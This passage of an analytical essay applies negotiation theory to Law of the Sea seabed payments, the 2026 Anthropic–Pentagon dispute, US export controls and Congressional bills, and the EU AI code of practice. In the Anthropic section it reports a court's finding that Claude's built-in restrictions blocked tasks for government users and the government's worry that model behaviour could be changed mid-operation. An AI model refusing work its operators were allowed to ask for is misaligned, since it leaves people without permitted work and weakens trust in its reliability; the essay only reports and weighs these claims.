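Developing countries expected mining to be very profitable and wanted a large total payment, whenever it came. Industrialised countries worried that some mines would barely make money, and wanted companies to keep more of their income in the early years. It therefore suited both sides to set low payments for weak or new mines and high payments for successful, established ones.

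In 1979 the US delegation ran 14 scenarios and found that the proposed terms weighed more heavily on marginal mines than on very profitable ones. It asked for a more progressive scale. Former members of the MIT team, by then on the US delegation, used a compact version of the model on an Apple II computer to test scores of possible compromises for Koh's staff. By prior agreement with the delegation, they gave these results only to Koh's group, so the group could explore an idea without revealing it to the Americans. MIT ran the final tests on its main computer.

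Koh's compromise had an application fee of $500,000, a minimum annual payment of $1 million, and two charges that varied:

| Charge | First period | After the company recovers its investment with interest |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty on metal sales | 2% | 4% |
| Share of mining profit, lowest step | 35% | 40% |
| Share of mining profit, middle step | 42.5% | 50% |
| Share of mining profit, highest step | 50% | 70% |

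The higher profit-share rates applied only to profit above a 10% and a 20% annual return on investment. The profit share covered profit from mining, not from transport or refining. Because a company might try to book its profit onshore, the terms attributed at least 25% of its total profit to mining.

A rough calculation from the baseline figures shows how this worked. In an early year with sales of $258 million, the company pays a royalty of about $5 million. Its profit after operating costs, depreciation over ten years and the royalty is about $103 million. A quarter of this counts as mining profit, and the authority's share of it is about $10 million, for a total payment of $15 million. If sales fall by 25%, the total payment falls to about $7 million without any renegotiation.

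The conference also received estimates of what whole projects would pay over 25 years. The table gives four of the six scenarios, in 1976 dollars:

| First-year sales | Capital cost | Real annual rise in metal prices | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total paid to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $227m | $605m | 1% | 9.8% | 8.6% | $429m |
| $258m | $493m | 0% | 15.4% | 13.8% | $574m |
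| $349m | $616m | 0% | 21.7% | 19.5% | $1,015m |
| $349m | $493m | 2.5% | 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964m |

Pessimists could see in the first row that a weak mine would keep most of its return, and optimists could see nearly $2 billion in the last row, so neither side had to persuade the other about metal prices. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) adds that a model lets negotiators abandon an entrenched position because the analysis has convinced them, which is easier to defend at home than conceding to an opponent.

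The forecasts soon looked too optimistic. Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1984) revised the model in *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture*, raising the estimated capital cost to $1,121 million, partly because of inflation, and lowering the baseline return to 9.2%. In their pessimistic case, the project lost money. They admitted that "no one knows with confidence what a deep ocean mining project will cost". Hillman (1985) estimated the return at about 7% in *Mining Deep Ocean Manganese Nodules*, a study for the US Bureau of Mines. A fixed annual charge based on the 1978 forecast could have ruined such a project, while Koh's terms would have charged it less.

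### The single negotiating text

A finance formula for one group still had to fit into a treaty that more than 150 delegations would accept. If 150 delegations each bargained with every other, they would need 11,175 separate conversations. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes six weeks of deadlock at the 1975 Geneva session. The delegations then asked the chairmen of the three main committees to prepare a single text reflecting the views the chairmen had heard.

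A United Nations note called the resulting text a "procedural device". It committed no delegation, and anyone could still propose amendments. A chairman would circulate a draft, listen to objections, revise it and circulate it again. Delegations could therefore criticise a clause without offering anything in return, and the chairman learned from their criticisms which changes might produce joint gains. Much of this happened in private. *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee* states that the committee, which dealt with coastal waters, held no formal meetings for a whole session and that no records of its informal meetings exist.

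The procedure gave the chairmen considerable power because a delegation that disliked a clause now had to argue for changing it. According to a United Nations record, each chairman took sole responsibility for his own part even after the parts became one composite text.

Koh says the conference also did not vote on any matter of substance until its final day, because the interests at stake were too serious for a majority to override. Avoiding votes made nearly every country a required party.

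### Adding and subtracting issues and parties

Combining the seabed with navigation and fishing allowed trades that no single subject offered alone, but it also meant that trouble in one area could hold up all the others. *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee*, written after eight years of work on the subject in the United Nations, called it "a major error" to negotiate the whole law of the sea at once and predicted that the conference would probably fail.

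A note to the 1983 article by Sebenius shows how adding parties can create a ZOPA by spreading risk. Suppose the uncertain value of a business follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To someone whose aversion to risk is γ, the business is worth a guaranteed sum of μ − γσ²/2. If the buyer's aversion γ_b is greater than the seller's γ_s, the buyer will offer less than the seller's minimum. But n identical buyers who share the business equally would together pay up to

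μ − γ_bσ²/(2n),

which exceeds the seller's minimum once n > γ_b/γ_s. For example, let μ be $100 million and σ $20 million, with γ_s = 0.05 and γ_b = 0.1 when values are in millions. The seller wants at least $90 million and a single buyer would pay only $80 million, but four buyers together would pay up to $95 million. Mining companies had a similar reason to form consortia, as Doelling observes.

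The United States later subtracted both a party and an issue from the seabed deal.

### How the package came apart

When the conference resumed in March 1981, delegates hoped to finish. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1981) reports that the new Reagan administration had announced shortly before that it would prolong the talks while it reviewed American policy. The review lasted a year and produced a long list of objections to the seabed rules, which did not include the payments to the authority.

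Koh and his colleagues tried to meet the practical concerns. They offered companies that had already invested an exclusive right to explore their sites, an automatic right to a mining contract once the convention took effect, and priority under its limits on production. A multinational consortium would qualify if just one of its members' home countries signed. Koh thought the production limits would have no practical effect, because on any reasonable projection there would be enough sites for everyone likely to want one.

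But much of the American objection was a matter of principle, which a model of mining costs could not settle. *The Law of the Sea Treaty*, another Heritage Foundation paper, says that the idea of a common heritage conflicted with American beliefs in private property, free enterprise and competition. On 30 April 1982 the United States, which had long insisted on consensus, called for a vote and was one of four countries to vote against the convention. In July President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign, but said that the parts not concerning the seabed were becoming customary international law.

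That last claim weakened the link between the issues. Let N be the value to the United States of the rest of the treaty, and C the cost it saw in the seabed rules. If refusing meant losing all of N, it should sign whenever N ≥ C. If it could keep a fraction q of N as a non-member, it should sign only if

(1 − q)N ≥ C.

With illustrative values of N = 10 and C = 4, the United States signs when q = 0 and refuses when q = 0.8. The Group of 77 had offered to agree on navigation in return for a seabed regime, but it could not easily deny navigation rights to a country that stayed out.

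In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement. They removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and reserved a seat for the United States on the council of the International Seabed Authority if it joined. They also replaced Koh's detailed payment terms, which the United States had not asked to change, with general principles. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) point out that the revised regime leaves almost all important policies for member states to decide within the Authority. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has not approved the convention.

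The Authority has therefore had to negotiate payments again. Its secretariat commissioned a new model from another MIT group, and the International Seabed Authority (2022) published a comparison with three other models. The authors had no direct access to one of these, a German government model, so they relied on a report and answers to their questions. Outsiders have found faults in this round's modelling too. Southern Fried Science's blog post *Updated financial model for deep sea mining makes more sense fewer dollars* argues that the 2018 model greatly overvalued manganese by assuming that all of it could be sold in a small specialised market.

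The national route has become a serious alternative. In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, invoked a clause intended to make the Authority finish its mining rules within two years. The rules were still unfinished in February 2026, when Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, reported that no commercial contract had been approved under the clause. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster licensing under the 1980 act, and within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Many members of the Authority consider mining outside the convention unlawful. The company can nonetheless compare any terms the Authority eventually offers with an American permit, an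 alternative that the negotiators of 1979 had hoped to make unnecessary.

### What carries over to AI commitments

Labs and regulators could build a shared model of what a safety commitment costs, with inputs for staff, computing power and weeks of delay. The model might help when they disagree about how burdensome a test is, as L and R did in the worked example. They would also be able to use the MIT team's methods by publishing every assumption, letting rivals challenge the model in front of each other, and running confidential tests for a mediator.

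Credible numbers would be harder to produce for AI labs. Outsiders could check the price of a mining ship against similar ships, and the engineering changed slowly enough that the model published in March 1978 was still usable when agreement was reached in August 1979. The greatest harm to a lab from a delay may be losing ground to rivals. How much ground it would lose depends on its own and its rivals' unreleased models and private plans, and can change within months.

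Koh's sliding payments also relied on sales, costs and profits, which accountants can audit. A regulator could make a lab's testing duties grow with its revenue or its spending on computing power. A duty that begins when a model becomes dangerous needs an agreed measure of danger, and promises that depend on a rival's conduct need a way to observe that conduct.

The inequality for the United States also applies to a lab or state deciding whether to join a safety agreement. A legal safe harbour can be reserved for those who sign, which gives each party a reason to join. A lower risk of catastrophe also benefits those who refuse, so it does not solve the hold-out problem of the three labs.

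## Anthropic and the United States government in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two disputes with the United States government in 2026. The first was with the government as a customer, over what the military may do with Claude, and the second was with the government as a regulator, over who may use Anthropic's newest models. An American company cannot walk away from its own government, so both disputes illustrate Sebenius's point that a party's alternatives can depend on what its counterpart does next.

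### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history from both sides' emails and sworn statements.

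In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing a wider deployment when the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

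The Department of War wanted the law, not a supplier, to limit what the military does. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that order, an exception for Anthropic would have given other suppliers a reason to ask for one.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that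 no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The department would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers.

Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* confirms that the deal followed the dispute. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

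Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws against it, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a narrower law.

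The label therefore still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

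### The government's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could change how Claude behaves and might do so during a military operation. He cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court file linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the department imposed the sanctions, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

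The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court also noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

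Part of this case has weakened. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Judge Lin found that the government had also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court replied that the department will need new versions, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes through training. This argument is better, because tests may miss a reluctance that appears only in rare situations, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's open insistence on limits gave the department a good reason to prefer another supplier, but it is weak evidence of planned sabotage.

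### How each side's alternatives changed

The table is a reconstruction from the court papers and press reports. Neither side has published its reservation value.

| Time | The department's alternative to a deal | Anthropic's alternative to accepting the department's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Keep using Claude under the old terms, or look elsewhere | Keep its existing work and perhaps lose the wider deployment |
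| Late February 2026 | Use Claude for six more months, then other suppliers | Lose federal work and many contractors' business, or supply Claude under compulsion |
| April 2026 | Prepare other suppliers, with one designation in force | Lose defence work, keep other customers and fight in court |
| Autumn 2026 | Use the other suppliers for classified work | The same, with less chance of regaining that work |

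A second supplier helped the department by raising its reservation value. Let V be what Claude is worth to the department without limits, and h the harm that it sees in the limits. Let W be the worth of the best rival model, and s the cost of switching to it. The department should accept the limits if

V − h ≥ W − s.

The Pentagon's reservation value depended on how hard it would be to replace Claude. In March, it would have been hard. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The military was reportedly also using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran, according to Fortune (2026). By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace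 Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

Suppose V is 100, h is 20 and W is 90. If the switching cost s is 40, the department's alternative is worth 50, and it should accept Claude with limits, worth 80. Once it has switched, s falls to 0 and the alternative is worth 90, so it should refuse the same terms. The six-month phase-out let the department keep using Claude while it switched. Amodei's offer to help with the move would also have made it easier for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, which suggests that he preferred losing the contract to giving up the limits.

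The threat of sanctions worked on Anthropic's side. Let b be the value of the contract to Anthropic, c the cost to it of giving up the limits, and P its loss from sanctions. Let q₀ be the chance that it suffers the sanctions if it refuses, and q₁ the chance if it accepts. It should accept if

c ≤ b + (q₀ − q₁)P.

Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Illustrative values are $3 billion for P, $0.2 billion for b and 60% for q₀. The figure for b is a generous estimate of the contract's value because it equals the contract's maximum revenue. Without a threat, Anthropic should accept only if giving up the limits costs it $0.2 billion or less, but that ceiling rises to $2 billion if there is a threat that accepting would certainly lift.

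Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs a matching assurance, since the target has no reason to comply if it expects punishment anyway. If q₁ is 50%, the most Anthropic should bear falls from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. The government's lawyers later wrote that the department feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms in February would not have spared Anthropic. Anthropic probably did not know this at the time, because Hegseth's ultimatum implied that signing would keep it safe.

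### Whether a deal was possible

The department had used Claude for two years with both limits in force, so a ZOPA existed before 2026. Some evidence suggests that one still existed in March. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The two had been exchanging proposed wording since December.

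That email is documented, but it is an inference that any wording would have been acceptable to decision-makers in both the government and the company. Negotiators sometimes say they are close to get a last concession. Michael also needed Hegseth's support, and probably the President's, after both had publicly ruled out compromise. Judge Lin saw one group inside the government negotiating while another punished the company. A deal could therefore have been within the ZOPA for Michael and Amodei but outside it for Hegseth.

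The two sides could also have agreed to part without sanctions. Amodei had offered an orderly handover, and the department was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic would clearly have preferred this to the designation. The department would have kept Claude during the transition and avoided two lawsuits, but it would have lost the chance to deter other suppliers from setting their own limits.

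### Testing the red lines

Anthropic may have been unwilling to give up its two limits on any terms. An unrestricted contract would then be worth minus infinity to the company, and no payment or threat could have produced agreement. Anthropic's conduct mostly fits this reading. It gave up its other restrictions but kept these two through months of talks, and it refused the ultimatum despite the prospect of losing billions. Amodei had said that dropping the two limits would erode the founders' purpose in setting up the company.

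On the other reading, the limits were bargaining positions. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered a procedure for exceptions, in which the department would phone the company for permission in real time. If his account is right, at least one limit was not absolute. But Anthropic would still have made the final decision, which was what the department most objected to.

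A single refusal cannot show which reading is right. If accepting would have lifted the threat, then under the figures above, refusing shows only that Anthropic valued the limits at more than $2 billion. A company willing to give them up for $5 billion would also have refused. Public statements also made it harder for Amodei to back down, however much he valued the limits at first.

His reasons suggest that evidence might have moved Anthropic more readily than money. If Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, a contingent term could have permitted that use once a later model passed agreed tests. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress could update it. The facts best fit the view that Anthropic would not have given up its limits for any realistic payment, but would have negotiated their exceptions and conditions.

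The government also had a red line. Hegseth wrote in a post that the department's demand for unrestricted lawful use "has never wavered and will never waver". Yet the department had worked under the limits for two years, and Michael was still exchanging drafts after the post. By April the National Security Agency, part of the department, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports in the court file. If Anthropic's usual limits applied there, the department's position was more flexible than Hegseth claimed.

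### Deals made under threat

Suppose Anthropic had signed on 27 February to avoid the sanctions. Whether this would have been a joint gain depends on the outcome used for comparison. The following invented scores set the old contract at 0 for both sides:

| Outcome | Lab | Government |
|---|---|---|
| The old contract continues | 0 | 0 |
| The parties separate without sanctions | −2 | 1 |
| The government imposes sanctions | −10 | −1 |
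| The lab accepts an unrestricted contract | −6 | 5 |

Compared with sanctions, the unrestricted contract gains the lab 4 points and the government 6. But the lab loses 6 points compared with the old contract and 4 compared with separation. The deal therefore benefits both sides only when compared with sanctions, an outcome that the government itself made worse.

With these scores, the government would do better to separate peacefully than to carry out its threat. The threat becomes believable if punishing one lab makes others more compliant. If that effect is worth 3 points, the government's score for sanctions rises from −1 to 2. Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, as warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The sanctions on Anthropic may therefore have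 lowered the reservation values of OpenAI, Google and xAI, even though those labs gained business from the sanctions.

An analyst predicting whether a party will sign is right to count the punishment as part of the no-deal outcome, but judging whether the deal created value requires choosing a baseline and defending it. Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how it compares with the normal or morally expected course of events. Neither court doubted that the department may choose its own suppliers, so the most defensible baseline is that the parties separate without sanctions. The unrestricted contract would not have been a joint gain compared with that baseline.

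Not every threat is wrong by this reasoning. The regulator in the worked example also used the prospect of a law to get a deal that left both labs worse off. Defenders of such a law would count the benefit to the public, which bears the risk but does not take part in the talks. The department can make a similar argument about soldiers who depend on its software. But legislators who adopt a general rule in advance give every lab the same warning, whereas Hegseth aimed his sanctions at one company during a negotiation with it.

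### Access to new models

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology after the company was sanctioned, even while the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together.

A June 2026 executive order then called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that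 week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). Fable was a limited version of Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users because of fears about cyberattacks.

The directive barred access by any foreign national, even inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that this included some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and they returned on 1 July, after 19 days. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the controls were being withdrawn, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach unauthorised users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand.

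The public knows little about the terms. The government had not disclosed the original directive when *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it in Just Security. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding details of the voluntary framework. The directive, the withdrawal and the return are documented. Lutnick's use of "now" suggests that Anthropic added some safeguard in between, but this is an inference, as is any link with the Pentagon dispute.

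The episode nevertheless changed what a lab could expect from refusing early access. Suppose cooperating would delay a release by 10 days, and refusing carries a probability q of a 19-day withdrawal. If every lost day does the lab equal harm, it should cooperate when 19q ≥ 10, or q is at least 53%. A day of withdrawal probably does more harm than a day of delay, because customers have already started to rely on the model. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold falls to 18%, so a legally voluntary framework can still leave most labs with little choice.

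The government's alternative also had drawbacks. Its directive cut off American users along with foreign ones, and kept out of use a model that its own agencies wanted. Both sides therefore had reasons to find terms for bringing the models back. Their return on 1 July shows that a ZOPA existed by then, but not how much each side conceded.

OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare regards the overall result as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI might have feared an export order of its own, shared the government's concerns about misuse, or wanted to protect its relationship with a large customer. The known facts fit any of these motives, so the limited release is weak evidence about OpenAI's reservation value.

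### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which is yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would give the government a direct alternative to a voluntary deal, so it would no longer have to rely on export controls. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms made such a law more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

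Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change a lab's alternatives the most, because the lab would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A lab that refused evaluation could then expect to have nothing to sell. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, the lab and the regulator would have more left to negotiate.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would make releasing a poorly tested model more expensive, so early testing would be cheaper by comparison. The regulator could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until then labs and officials would bargain largely with the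 alternatives they have now.

A statute could also protect labs. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If a bill gave labs notice, published criteria and a right of appeal, they would have less to fear from a sudden order. They would gain much less if the Commerce Department could still use export controls whenever it disliked the outcome of the new process.

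None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so labs could not accept stricter federal rules in exchange for relief from state ones. That trade might otherwise have served the same purpose as the safe harbour in the worked example. The provisions that Transformer describes also do not cover the terms on which the military buys AI. A lab that wanted contractual limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons would still have to negotiate them with a department that now has other suppliers.

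## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a voluntary code of practice that gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. A provider that refuses to sign must show compliance in another way, so the law largely determines its no-deal outcome.

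### What a signature is worth

Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) puts the threshold for these extra duties at 10^25 computing operations in training.

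The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for formal technical standards written by European standards bodies, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the code's benefit by describing it with that term. The code's first draft also stated that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

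A lab deciding whether to sign can ignore the costs that it would bear either way. Let e be the extra cost of following the code, beyond what the Act itself requires, and a the cost of proving compliance by another route. Let F be the loss from an enforcement case, and let p_s and p_n be the chances of such a case if the lab signs and if it doesn't. The lab should sign when

e + p_s F ≤ a + p_n F.

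A company bears the cost of the Act's own duties whether or not it signs the code, so it can think the Act is a bad law and still do better by signing. For example, a company with a turnover of $200 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $6 billion. If refusing to sign raises the chance of that fine by one percentage point, signing saves the company an expected $60 million. It should then refuse only if following the code would cost over $60 million more than complying with the Act another way.

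The Commission said that companies that didn't sign the code could expect more scrutiny, according to Euronews (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories expected smaller fines. Two lawyers quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* questioned how voluntary the code was and warned that companies outside it faced immediate legal risk. But the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so for the first year the threat was mostly of later enforcement.

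The Act also gave the Commission an alternative, which was to write common rules itself if the drafters failed to finish an adequate code by August 2025. Labs could still delay or weaken the code, but they could not escape detailed rules just by blocking it.

### From the first draft to the final text

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The experts published the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, after receiving nearly 430 submissions. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* (2024).

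The procedure resembled the single negotiating text at the Law of the Sea conference, since the chairs wrote a draft, collected objections and revised it. But the participants in Brussels had no veto. The large labs had influence because they could refuse to sign, and a code without them would have been of little use to the Commission. The experts also held workshops specifically for providers, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists alongside a survey and the working groups' meetings.

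Some terms became weaker over the drafts and others became more exact:

| Term | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | A measure on independent expert assessment | A separate commitment, with exceptions | Required, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Labs set up reporting procedures | Tighter reporting commitments | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
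| Systemic risks that every lab must assess | Six types | Four types | Four types, plus a search for others |
| Performance indicators | Promised for later drafts | Dropped | None |

The final text requires labs to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A lab can skip the evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards. The code doesn't specify how much access is adequate, so a reluctant lab could offer little.

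The final code requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. These deadlines make violations of the code easier to identify, although a regulator still has to learn that an incident happened.

The first draft's six risks were cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; loss of control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; and the use of AI to automate AI research. The core list no longer includes the last two as separate items. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that labs must still look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A lab therefore has to consider discrimination, but it has more say in whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk of its model.

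The first draft planned to use the indicators in contingent terms. If a model had a certain dangerous capability, the lab would have to put certain safeguards in place, and the indicators would guide those safeguards. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". The final text keeps the contingent term but lets labs define most of the trigger by setting their own risk thresholds in their safety frameworks, subject to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

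The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who wrote the safety chapter said they had made "difficult trade-offs" and worked within "challenging legal constraints", but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

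### Who signed, and why

The Commission named the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Its list now has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent.

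The companies' reasons varied:

- Anthropic said that the code would advance transparency, safety and accountability.
- Google signed while warning that European AI rules could have unintended consequences, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported.
- xAI supported the safety chapter but said that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright terms overreached.
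- Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a post quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

These statements are documented, but the companies' reservation values are not. Google's decision fits the inequality above, because signing can be worthwhile even for a company that dislikes the law. Kaplan's statement suggests Meta thought e, the extra cost of the code, was high. Meta might also have expected to prove compliance cheaply, or doubted that the Commission would fine an American company. Bertuzzi reported that the United States government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta would have found refusal more attractive if it held any of these beliefs, but its decision alone cannot show which mattered.

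### Too weak or too strict?

Some critics argue that the labs diluted the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent" and that the code gives providers considerable discretion over how they comply. The paper cites Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati's article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The loss of the indicators, the exceptions for external evaluation and the shorter list of core risks support this criticism.

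The drafts are weaker evidence about who caused the changes. The drafters also had to stay within the Act, and they may have dropped some ideas as unworkable. An opening draft can include demands that the drafters expect to give up. Showing that labs were responsible would require their written comments and a record of which ones the drafters accepted, and even then the incident deadlines would be evidence against steady dilution.

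Meta and xAI make the opposite complaint, a version of which law firms raised early on. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* observed that the first draft introduced obligations not in the Act. This is partly true of the final text too. The Act requires evaluation of the most advanced models but lets providers use internal or external testing as appropriate, while the code normally expects independent evaluators.

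However, the code has to add some detail to the Act, because repeating the Act would not show labs how to comply. The Act also requires state-of-the-art model evaluation, and the code's drafters could reasonably conclude that this includes outside testing. Both complaints can be partly right, because a term can be weaker than it was in the first draft and still require more than the law does.

### Signing one chapter

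xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. The Commission accepted this, but says that xAI must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting its transparency and copyright obligations. The chapters were already partly separable, because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

In the following invented example, a score of 0 represents proving compliance with that part of the law another way. The regulator's scores show how much it values each signature.

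| Chapter | Lab X | Lab Y | Regulator, per signature |
|---|---|---|---|
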